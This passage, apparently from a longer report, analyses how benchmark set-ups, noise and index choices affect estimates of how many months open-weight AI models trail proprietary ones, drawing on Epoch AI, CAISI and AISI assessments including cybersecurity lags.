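With 15 tasks, each one is worth 6.7 points, so a few tasks can produce a large difference in pass rate. The largest harness effect the team measured on these tasks was GPT-4o's drop from 0.667 to 0.400. Eight tasks changed, six for the worse and two for the better. Under a sign test, a split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time by luck alone. The team therefore presents the comparison as a set of estimates rather than a test.

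Chance affects scores on large benchmarks too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

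### Time limits, token limits and machines

A time limit makes a benchmark partly a test of speed. This seems to explain the drop of up to 29.9 points between two harnesses mentioned earlier. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that a larger budget per task closed the gap, so the model had run out of time in the slower harness. A slow host can have the same effect, because an open-weight model completes fewer steps in two hours on a busy server than on a fast one.

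Limits on output also affect some models more than others. Terminal-Bench's maintainers report that on version 4.0, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet sometimes hit the time limit or the output cap. They had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, and they note that it might have helped.

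The computing resources available to each task also affect pass rates. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares six resource levels for one Claude model, run in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The pass rate was 6 points higher with no resource cap than at the strictest level, where the system killed a task's container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allocation.

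Raising the memory allocation to three times the recommended amount cut crashes from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but hardly changed the pass rate, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the pass rate rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra memory was helping the model solve tasks. On one task that requires fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a full set of Python data-science packages, which exhausts a small container's memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and pass. A memory limit can therefore change the gap between two models as well as both their scores.

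The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, but did not measure the variation. It advises doubting any lead under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. The standard error still matters, because on a benchmark of 89 tasks a lead usually has to exceed 3 points to be distinguishable from chance.

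### Simulated customers, revised tasks and faulty hosts

Changing the user simulator changes the test, because a simulator that forgets a detail or gives in too early can make an agent fail even when it did nothing wrong. Barres and colleagues found that the simulator in τ²-bench had critical error rates of 12% in retail and 6% in telecom. If each of those errors made the agent fail a task it would otherwise have solved, a flawless simulator would raise scores by up to 12 and 6 points. The real effect is probably smaller, since some of those attempts would have failed anyway. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues rightly kept the simulator fixed throughout, but they used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also one of the agents they tested.

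When Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points. Nine of the 28 had broken because software they downloaded had changed since the benchmark's release, and eight gave too little time or memory for at least one valid solution. The ranking of agents barely changed. *Benchmarks as Software* reports a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions across 19 agents. Rankings of models therefore carry over fairly well from one version to the next, but scores from different versions can't be compared.

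There is also no fixed number of points to add to convert a Terminal-Bench 2.0 score to a 2.1 score. Wu and colleagues' trained model scored 52.8% on 2.0 and 58.1% on 2.1, while Pi and colleagues' model scored 27.4% on 2.0 in their own test and 27.9% on 2.1 in Wu and colleagues' test. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have shown whether old results are still valid. A change in the first number means that testers must rerun the tasks, a change in the second means that they must regrade the recorded attempts, and a change in the third means that the old scores stand. Under that rule, the update from 2.0 to 2.1 would have changed the first number, because it requires rerunning the tasks.

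Faulty serving is mainly a problem for open-weight models, because many companies host the same weights and each makes its own choices about how to run them. A host may store the parameters with fewer bits to save memory, format the conversation differently from the training format, cut off long answers, or fail to recognise some of the model's tool calls. When one of these errors makes a task fail, the tester sees only the failure. Developers usually serve their proprietary models themselves, so these errors tend to make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

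The simplest way to check whether the host caused a low score is to try a second host. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B scored zero on their own data-extraction benchmark when it had to do all the work itself. It also scored zero on a second host, which stored the parameters in 16 bits instead of 8, so the first host probably wasn't the cause.

### Two scores for the same untrained model

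Two papers from 2026 report results from training Qwen3.5-27B on synthetic trajectories. In *FACET*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the model solves 40.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 before that training and 47.6% after. Wu and colleagues (2026) report 46.2% before and 58.1% after. The first team's trained model scores only 1.4 points higher than the second team's untrained one.

Both teams name Terminus 2 as the harness and set the temperature to 1.0. The table lists what else they disclose. Context is the amount of text a model can take in at once.

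| | Shi and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.8% | 46.2% |
| Trained model | 47.6% | 58.1% |
| Runs | 3 | 6 |
| Time limit per attempt | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Context, untrained model | the model's maximum | 256,000 tokens |
| Context, trained model | 32,768 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
| Format of the model's replies | not given | XML |
| Processors and memory | not given | 12 cores, 32 GiB |

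Luck may account for some of the 5.4-point difference between the untrained scores. Both scores come from the same 89 tasks, so the choice of tasks doesn't contribute to the difference. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3.9 points in both set-ups, the difference between a six-run average and a three-run average has a standard error of √(3.9²/6 + 3.9²/3), or about 2.8 points. The observed difference is nearly twice that, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it.

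Context length is unlikely to explain the difference for the untrained model, which had at least as much context in Shi and colleagues' test. The other possible causes are the time limit, the machines and the reply format. Wu and colleagues allowed twice as much time and used large containers. Anthropic measured a gap between tight and unlimited resources that is as big as the whole difference. Wu and colleagues also used an XML version of Terminus 2, which Pi and colleagues describe as using JSON replies, where one misplaced quotation mark can make a reply unreadable. Neither team changed these settings one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Time and machines seem the most likely causes, since other tests have shown that both can change scores by this much.

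Wu and colleagues list Shi and colleagues' 47.6% next to their own 58.1%, but about half of that 10.5-point lead existed before either team did any training. It is fairer to compare each team's gain over its own starting point, which was 11.9 points for Wu and colleagues and 6.8 for Shi and colleagues. This comparison is still imperfect because Shi and colleagues gave their trained model much less context than the untrained one, which may have lowered its score. Their 6.8-point gain is only about two standard errors, but it is probably real because they found similar gains with the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions (7.1 and 8.2 points).

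### Whether two reported scores can be compared

1. Check the benchmark's version, the set of tasks and the scoring rule. If any of them differs, don't compare the scores.
2. Compare the set-ups on the points listed at the end of the previous section, and on the machines and the user simulator as well.
3. Look for a model that both sources tested in the same condition, ideally the untrained starting model. If its two scores differ by more than luck in the runs allows, compare each source's gain over its own baseline and ignore the absolute scores.
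4. Work out the standard error of the difference, task by task if the results are available. Treat a gap of less than two standard errors as a tie.
5. If the set-ups are undocumented, ask for a wider gap. Three points beyond chance is a minimum for coding benchmarks, and the Qwen3.5-27B scores suggest five or six.
6. If the answer still matters and the gap is too small, run both models in one set-up.

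## Turning scores into a lag in months

If a proprietary model outscores an open-weight one under the same conditions by more than chance would explain, a tester can report the lead in points, odds or months. Each of these measures can mislead.

The same gap in percentage points means different things at different places on the scale. A model that scores 55% when its rival scores 45% fails almost as often as the rival, while a model that scores 95% when its rival scores 85% fails a third as often. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages several benchmarks. It regularly replaces old benchmarks with harder ones, so a five-point gap on one version of the index isn't the same as a five-point gap on the next. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year or so later, even though the best models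 went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 45% to 55% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while going from 85% to 95% multiplies them by 3.4, which matches the intuition that the second gap is larger. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. But tripling the odds can raise a model's success rate from 50% to 75% or from 1% to 3%, and a user whose tasks all fall in the 1% group would barely notice the improvement.

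A lag in months is easier to plan around, and it allows comparisons between benchmarks with different scales. But it depends on how fast the best models are improving. If progress doubles in speed, an open-weight model that stays three months behind is twice as far behind in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thought Moonshot's new open-weight model trailed by fewer months than its predecessors but worried that "the months are denser now". If progress instead stops, the lag keeps growing even though the gap in ability stays the same.

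### Looking back, looking forward

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reached several of the same scores, 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025.

The backward-looking lag is how long ago proprietary models were at the level open-weight models have now. It was 4.3 months on the day R1 came out. The forward-looking lag, which is how long open-weight models will need to reach today's best, was also 4.3 months on the day o1-preview came out, but nobody could have measured it in September 2024 because R1 didn't exist yet. People who worry about the spread of dangerous abilities mostly want the forward-looking lag, but they can only calculate the backward-looking one.

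The threshold method turns this kind of comparison into a procedure.

1. Choose a benchmark and mark off thresholds, usually at every 5% of the score.
2. For each threshold, find the first proprietary model to cross it, and start a clock on its release date.
3. Stop the clock when the first open-weight model crosses the same threshold. The time elapsed is one data point.
4. Throw out a data point if the benchmark's testers skipped a model that would probably have crossed first. If the same two models meet at several thresholds of one benchmark, count them once.
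5. Assign each data point to the release date of the open-weight model, and draw a smoothed trend through all of them.

The last step, dating each lag by the open-weight model's release, avoids making recent lags look too short. If an analyst in June dated them by the proprietary model's release instead, the only lags available for proprietary models released in March would be those that had already ended, all three months or less. The recent lag would look short because the longer ones would still be running.

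It also means that a data point can overstate the lag of the model that produced it. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, produced a data point of about ten months, though it was not that far behind the best models overall. The figure was that high because Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to cross a threshold that a proprietary model had crossed about ten months earlier.

A 2026 analysis applied the method to 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, and obtained about 110 data points. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, whose questions developers can't download. In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and then grew. Few of the 17 benchmarks are agentic, so these figures measure the lag in general rather than on agentic tasks specifically.

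The analysts list several weaknesses. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and proprietary models get more chances at one because testers tend to run more of them. Some older scores come from the developers, and the Terminal-Bench scores come from different harnesses. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the decisions about which data points to discard, and the analysts overruled it only to include more data.

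Some of the difference between public and private benchmarks may also be an artefact. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and proprietary models had answered some questions from two others through their makers' services. Testers with private questions often run open-weight models on outside hosts, whose faults can lower scores. These problems would all lengthen the measured lag on private benchmarks. The analysts nonetheless suspect that the main cause is open-weight developers training towards public benchmarks. They also guess that the lag on real work is longer still, and they seem right to label this as speculation.

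### Many benchmarks on one scale

The threshold method needs benchmarks that have tested nearly all the important models, and there aren't many. Item response theory gets round this. Psychologists developed it to compare students who had sat different exams, and it treats AI models as the students. In its simplest form, the chance that a model solves a task is

$$p = \sigma(\theta - \delta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

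Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, 88%. A given gap in θ multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, and a gap of 1.1 triples them.

A computer estimates θ and δ by finding the values that best reproduce all the recorded successes and failures together. Two models that have never attempted the same task can still be compared if other models' results link the tasks they attempted. If every model scores 15% on a new benchmark, the fit assigns it a high difficulty and leaves the models' estimated abilities roughly unchanged. CAISI used this form of the theory to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

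The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, following *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's ECI and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Moving from an ECI of 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gap in ability is therefore 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, which is a good reason not to average raw points.

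Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and every other score is relative to those two. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch refits all the ECI scores when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

The index's units have no meaning by themselves, but Epoch AI has compared them with the time horizons measured by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a model eight points behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

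The index uses a single number to describe a model's ability, so a model that is excellent at programming and poor at mathematics gets a middling ECI that describes neither skill well. Epoch also warns that, because it relies on many public benchmarks, the lag may be understated if open-weight developers train for those benchmarks more than other developers do.

### Epoch's averages

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed proprietary ones by an average of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and seven ECI points since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months and eight points.

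Epoch describes the second lag as slightly larger, but the half-month difference is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate. The method also changed, from averaging over levels of ability in the 2025 figure to averaging over days in the 2026 figure.

Both depend on a rule about ties that favors open-weight models. In the 2026 version, an open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier proprietary one unless the proprietary one is better in more than 95% of the resampled datasets that Epoch uses to measure uncertainty. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag grows from four months to six.

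Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shows how much a tie rule can matter. It had an ECI of 128.1. GPT-4o, released 71 days earlier, had 128.4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about a month before Llama, had 130.0. By the scores alone, Llama was at least 71 days behind. But Epoch treated Llama as tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best proprietary model at the time, so the lag was zero.

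The lag also depends on which groups of models are compared. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This is longer than the open-weight lag, partly because Meta's Llama models, which kept the open-weight lag short in 2024, are American.

Epoch published a later estimate for cybersecurity in October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity version of the index, matched the scores proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier. This estimate does not update the four-month average, because the cybersecurity version uses many benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

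### Why the lag grows between releases

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open-weight model's lag as the time between the day a proprietary model with an equal or higher score first became publicly available and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes this index as an estimate from item response theory across the company's own tests, so it stays comparable over time, unlike the Intelligence Index.

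| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights appeared | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days | |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | 177 days |

R1's 130 days lead back to o1-preview, the same pair as in the threshold method's example.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scores 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag was still measured between the same two models and had grown by 29 days, to 93. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and had been out for only two days, so its lag had hardly grown.

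The lag of open-weight models as a group therefore rises by one day every day and drops when a better open-weight model appears. If Moonshot published K3's weights on the planned date of 27 July, K3.1 Pro came 100 days later. Unless another open-weight model overtook K3 in between, the lag rose from 95 days to nearly 195 and then fell to 64. The average over that period was about 145 days. A developer or journalist who quotes the lag on release day is quoting its lowest value, whereas Epoch's daily average for 2026 includes the rise between releases.

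A new proprietary model can widen the gap in points overnight, while the backward-looking lag rises by only one day. On 3 December, the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 93-day lag does not show how long open-weight models will take to gain those 31 points.

### Kimi K3, by three indices

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days people disagreed about whether it had caught up with proprietary models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put K3's lag at about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and about five months on the ECI. Raschka's figure on the Progress Index is 95 days, or just over three months.

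These figures use different start dates and different rules. scaling01 counts from the announcement, while Raschka counts from the release of the weights. The weights were expected by 27 July, according to a joint assessment by the British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). scaling01 also estimates a point between the proprietary models just above and just below K3, while Raschka uses the one above. The next table applies Raschka's rule to all three indices. The model in the middle row is an inference, based on OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 95 days before 27 July.

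| Index | First proprietary model at K3's level | Lag from 16 July | Lag from 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Fable 5, 9 June | 37 days | 48 days |
| Progress Index | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 84 days | 95 days |
| ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 133 days | 144 days |

The choice of start date accounts for only 11 days, but it matters for questions about misuse. Customers could use K3 from 16 July. Nobody outside Moonshot could retrain it or remove its safeguards until the company released the weights, so the later date is the right one for those questions.

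The matching rule makes a larger difference. On the Intelligence Index, the lag from 16 July is 37 days to the model above K3, 49 days to the model below, and 88 days if measured between smooth trends fitted to American and Chinese releases. On the ECI, the same three rules give 133, 161 and 185 days. scaling01 prefers trends because they don't depend on when companies release models. But a trend fitted mostly to older models hides a sudden improvement, and people were arguing about whether K3 was one.

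The largest difference, 96 days, comes from the index. K3's results were unusually uneven. It ranked first in a test of web-page design and did very well at writing fast code for graphics cards, but on FrontierMath it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 calculates that agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, whose weights Artificial Analysis sets by hand. K3's ECI also drew on mathematics, factual knowledge and chess puzzles, where K3 was weaker.

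The choice of benchmarks probably explains more of the difference than item response theory does, although the index without item response theory has the shortest lag. datamager's index applies item response theory to Artificial Analysis's scores and puts K3 at 1846 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best proprietary model on it, at 1900. datamager considers two rates of progress for the best models, 302 and 519 points a year. At those rates, the 54-point gap is 1.2 to 2.1 months of progress, close to the lag on the Intelligence Index.

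The five-month figure is also quite uncertain. K3 had no official ECI at the time, so scaling01 computed a preliminary one of 155.5 from the available benchmarks, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Compared with the scores Epoch published in May, the bottom of that interval corresponds to a lag of about seven months and the top to just under three. The Progress Index result falls inside this range, so it may be consistent with the ECI, but the Intelligence Index result falls well outside it.

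Commentators' informal estimates fell in the middle. Interconnects suggested three to five months, and thezvi suggested at least four, with a median guess of six. None of the three indices measures agentic work alone. The Intelligence Index comes closest, so its short lag is the most relevant here, but developers who train towards benchmarks often target it.

### Forecasting the forward-looking lag

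Forecasters extend past trends to estimate how long open-weight models will need to reach today's best, so their results depend on every choice above. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) did this in June with the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December. On that date, Raschka found a lag of 93 days, though on the Progress Index.

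Dborin did not take the line very seriously. The same calculation on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis gave an average lag of just under five months, which stayed flat throughout. The lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures grew a little.

scaling01 tried a forecast with the ECI, aimed at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched for a limited group on 7 April 2026. Its estimated ECI was 161. The trend for Chinese models reaches that level in March 2027, a forward-looking lag of 11 months, with a 90% band of about 9 to 14. Moonshot's own trend is steeper and gives 8.6 months. Both are much longer than K3's backward-looking lag of about five months on the same index, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models before it.

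Later results suggest that the 11-month forecast was too long. Fable 5's ECI of 160 is nearly level with Mythos Preview's, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by 4 November, seven months after Mythos Preview appeared. This test is imperfect because K3's lag was already seven weeks shorter on the Progress Index than on the ECI. The wait from Fable 5's release on 9 June was at most 148 days, still considerably longer than the backward-looking lags of 95 days for K3 and 64 days for K3.1 Pro at release.

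## Large open-weight models on agentic tasks run by independent testers

Most of the lags above come from indices that combine scores from many sources. CAISI instead tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, using the same harness and limits for every model, and found a lag of eight months. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of two months.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, so no outside host could degrade the model. Every model used the same simple ReAct harness from the Inspect testing framework. Each could use up to 1 million weighted tokens per task on two of the agentic benchmarks and 500,000 on the third, SWE-bench Verified.

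The weighting matters because a harness resends the whole history to the model at every step, and rereading old text takes little compute. An output token counts as 1, a new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, new or repeated, adds another 0.02. For example, an attempt with 100,000 output tokens, 200,000 new input tokens and 5 million input tokens in total uses 100,000 + 46,000 + 100,000 = 246,000 weighted tokens, about a quarter of the larger budget.

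CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to rule out errors in its set-up. This is a good check that the model was running properly, but GPQA-Diamond needs no tools, so it could miss a fault in how the harness parsed V4 Pro's tool calls.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
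| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported faults | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | security puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
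| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The first three are agentic. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the security puzzles from a subset of them.

PortBench is an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which the model gets a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in a different programming language. The score is the percentage of hidden tests that the new version passes. V4 Pro scored 44%, but it may have completed far fewer than 44% of the programs, because partly working versions also add to the score.

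V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. The first gap is just over two standard errors and the second nearly six, based on the standard errors CAISI published later. The harness could plausibly account for the 7-point gap, given how much scores moved between harnesses in the studies described earlier, but it could explain the 34-point gap only if it suited V4 Pro unusually badly, as Goose did Qwen3.8-27B.

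### From 460 points to odds

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, with equal weight for each of the five domains (security, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics). GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. If every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, V4 Pro's odds are lower by a factor of 3^2.3, or about 12. The tripling is rounded, however. In a later report CAISI gives the scale as a factor of ten for every 400 points, so the ratio is

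$$10^{(1260-800)/400} = 10^{1.15} \approx 14$$

The scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro each have a 95% interval of ±28 points. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, with a range of about 11 to 18 times if the errors in the two scores are independent. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so V4 Pro's are about 0.64 to 1, which is a 39% chance.

The odds ratio calculated from benchmark totals is much smaller. On the security puzzles, scores of 71% and 32% give a ratio of about five. This is compatible with a ratio of 14 on each task because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves half the tasks 99.9% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. If V4 Pro's odds were 14 times lower on every task, it would solve the first half 98.6% of the time and the second half about 10% of the time. The totals would be 80% and 54%,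 which give an odds ratio of only 3.4.

### Two months or eight

By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. By CAISI's, it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old. CAISI's own results suggest a reason for this difference other than inflated scores from DeepSeek.

In CAISI's runs, V4 Pro also matches or beats Opus 4.6 on the five science and mathematics benchmarks, so a tester who used only those five would agree with DeepSeek. V4 Pro is 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the security puzzles and ARC-AGI-2, which DeepSeek's report does not include. Most of the six-month disagreement therefore comes from the two sides' choice of benchmarks. CAISI's overall score for Opus 4.6 is 999, which means its odds of solving a given task are about three times V4 Pro's.

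V4 Pro may do so much better on SWE-bench Verified than on PortBench because developers can train on SWE-bench Verified's public problems but not on PortBench's. Another possible reason is that PortBench's tasks are longer or harder. Small differences in reliability build up over a long task. If one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 92%, the first has a 94% chance of completing three steps and the second 78%. Over ten steps, their chances fall to 82% and 43%.

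Familiarity is probably not the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on the security puzzles, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark. CAISI had found the same pattern in late 2025, when Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by half a point on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, by about 7 points on SWE-bench Verified (56.2% to 63.0%), and by more than 33 points on Cybench, another public set of security puzzles. It is hard to say how much each explanation contributes without a private benchmark of short tasks and a public one of long tasks.

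### Can outsiders trust a private benchmark?

Keeping PortBench private protects it against leaks, but outsiders can't check it for faulty tests like those the maintainers of Terminal-Bench had to repair, or see whether its tasks happen to suit American models. Sceptics have more reason to want to see the tasks because CAISI is an American government body assessing a Chinese competitor. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench but gave no date.

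More broadly, if choosing different benchmarks can move the lag from two months to eight, the result depends heavily on who chooses them. Weighting the domains equally is also a choice. It makes abstract reasoning a fifth of the total, even though the V4 Pro test measured it with a single benchmark.

CAISI replies that it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. That rules out the worst kind of cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the suite is representative, since a tester can commit in advance to an unbalanced set. The stronger defence is that the result doesn't depend on PortBench alone. V4 Pro also trails by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which is run by the ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI. British testers using their own tasks also found V4 Pro at least five months behind, though only in cybersecurity.

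For choosing a model for agentic work, CAISI's figure seems a better guide than DeepSeek's, because the benchmarks on which the two agree are mostly question-and-answer tests. However, CAISI's eight-month lag is an overall figure, and CAISI did not publish a separate one for agentic tasks.

Models with equal token budgets can differ in cost. CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

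### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. CAISI used the same harness and budgets as for V4 Pro. It ran a compressed copy of the weights, which seems to be what Z.ai serves to users, and reproduced Z.ai's scores on two question-and-answer benchmarks.

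GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, it scored 41.7%, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 43.8% for V4 Pro. The standard errors for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on PortBench are about 5 points each. Although GLM-5.2 has a shorter overall lag, it shows no visible progress on PortBench, where V4 Pro trailed its rivals most clearly.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

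The assessment also shows that the set-up can affect scores even on plain questions. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also ran the proprietary models with some of their safeguards off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. Ordinary customers use these models with the safeguards on, so they may get less from them on security tasks than the comparison suggests.

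### Lags in cybersecurity

Independent testers have done the most work on how far open-weight models lag on agentic tasks in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for recent open-weight models, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

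The range comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, with five attempts per task. The second uses simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a long sequence of steps unaided. The main network has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.

| Tester and test | Open-weight model | Comparable proprietary model | Lag |
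|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with the same proprietary model using largely different tasks, which makes the four-month figure more credible. The lag was longer on the simulated networks. V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models even at its release. This fits the idea that open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because there are few networks and a model can stall because it lacks security knowledge or because it loses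 track of a long plan.

AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates the open-weight models because it did not tune anything for them. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro, both open-weight models. About 70 attempts with V4 Pro cost as much as one with Opus, although repeated attempts help little with a step that the model can never complete.

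Kimi K3, tested a few weeks later, clearly outperformed GLM-5.2. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole sequence in one of ten attempts, while the two best proprietary models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, a public security benchmark, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points between reports mean little. The testers described K3 as significantly below the latest proprietary models but did not express the gap in months.

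Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months probably doesn't mean the gap has widened since AISI's estimate of four to seven, because AISI compares release dates, whereas Epoch counts back from October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on the cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 by 17 August, when GPT-5.4 was a little over five months old and GPT-5.5 a little under four. Comparing release dates, as AISI does, gives a lag of four to five months.

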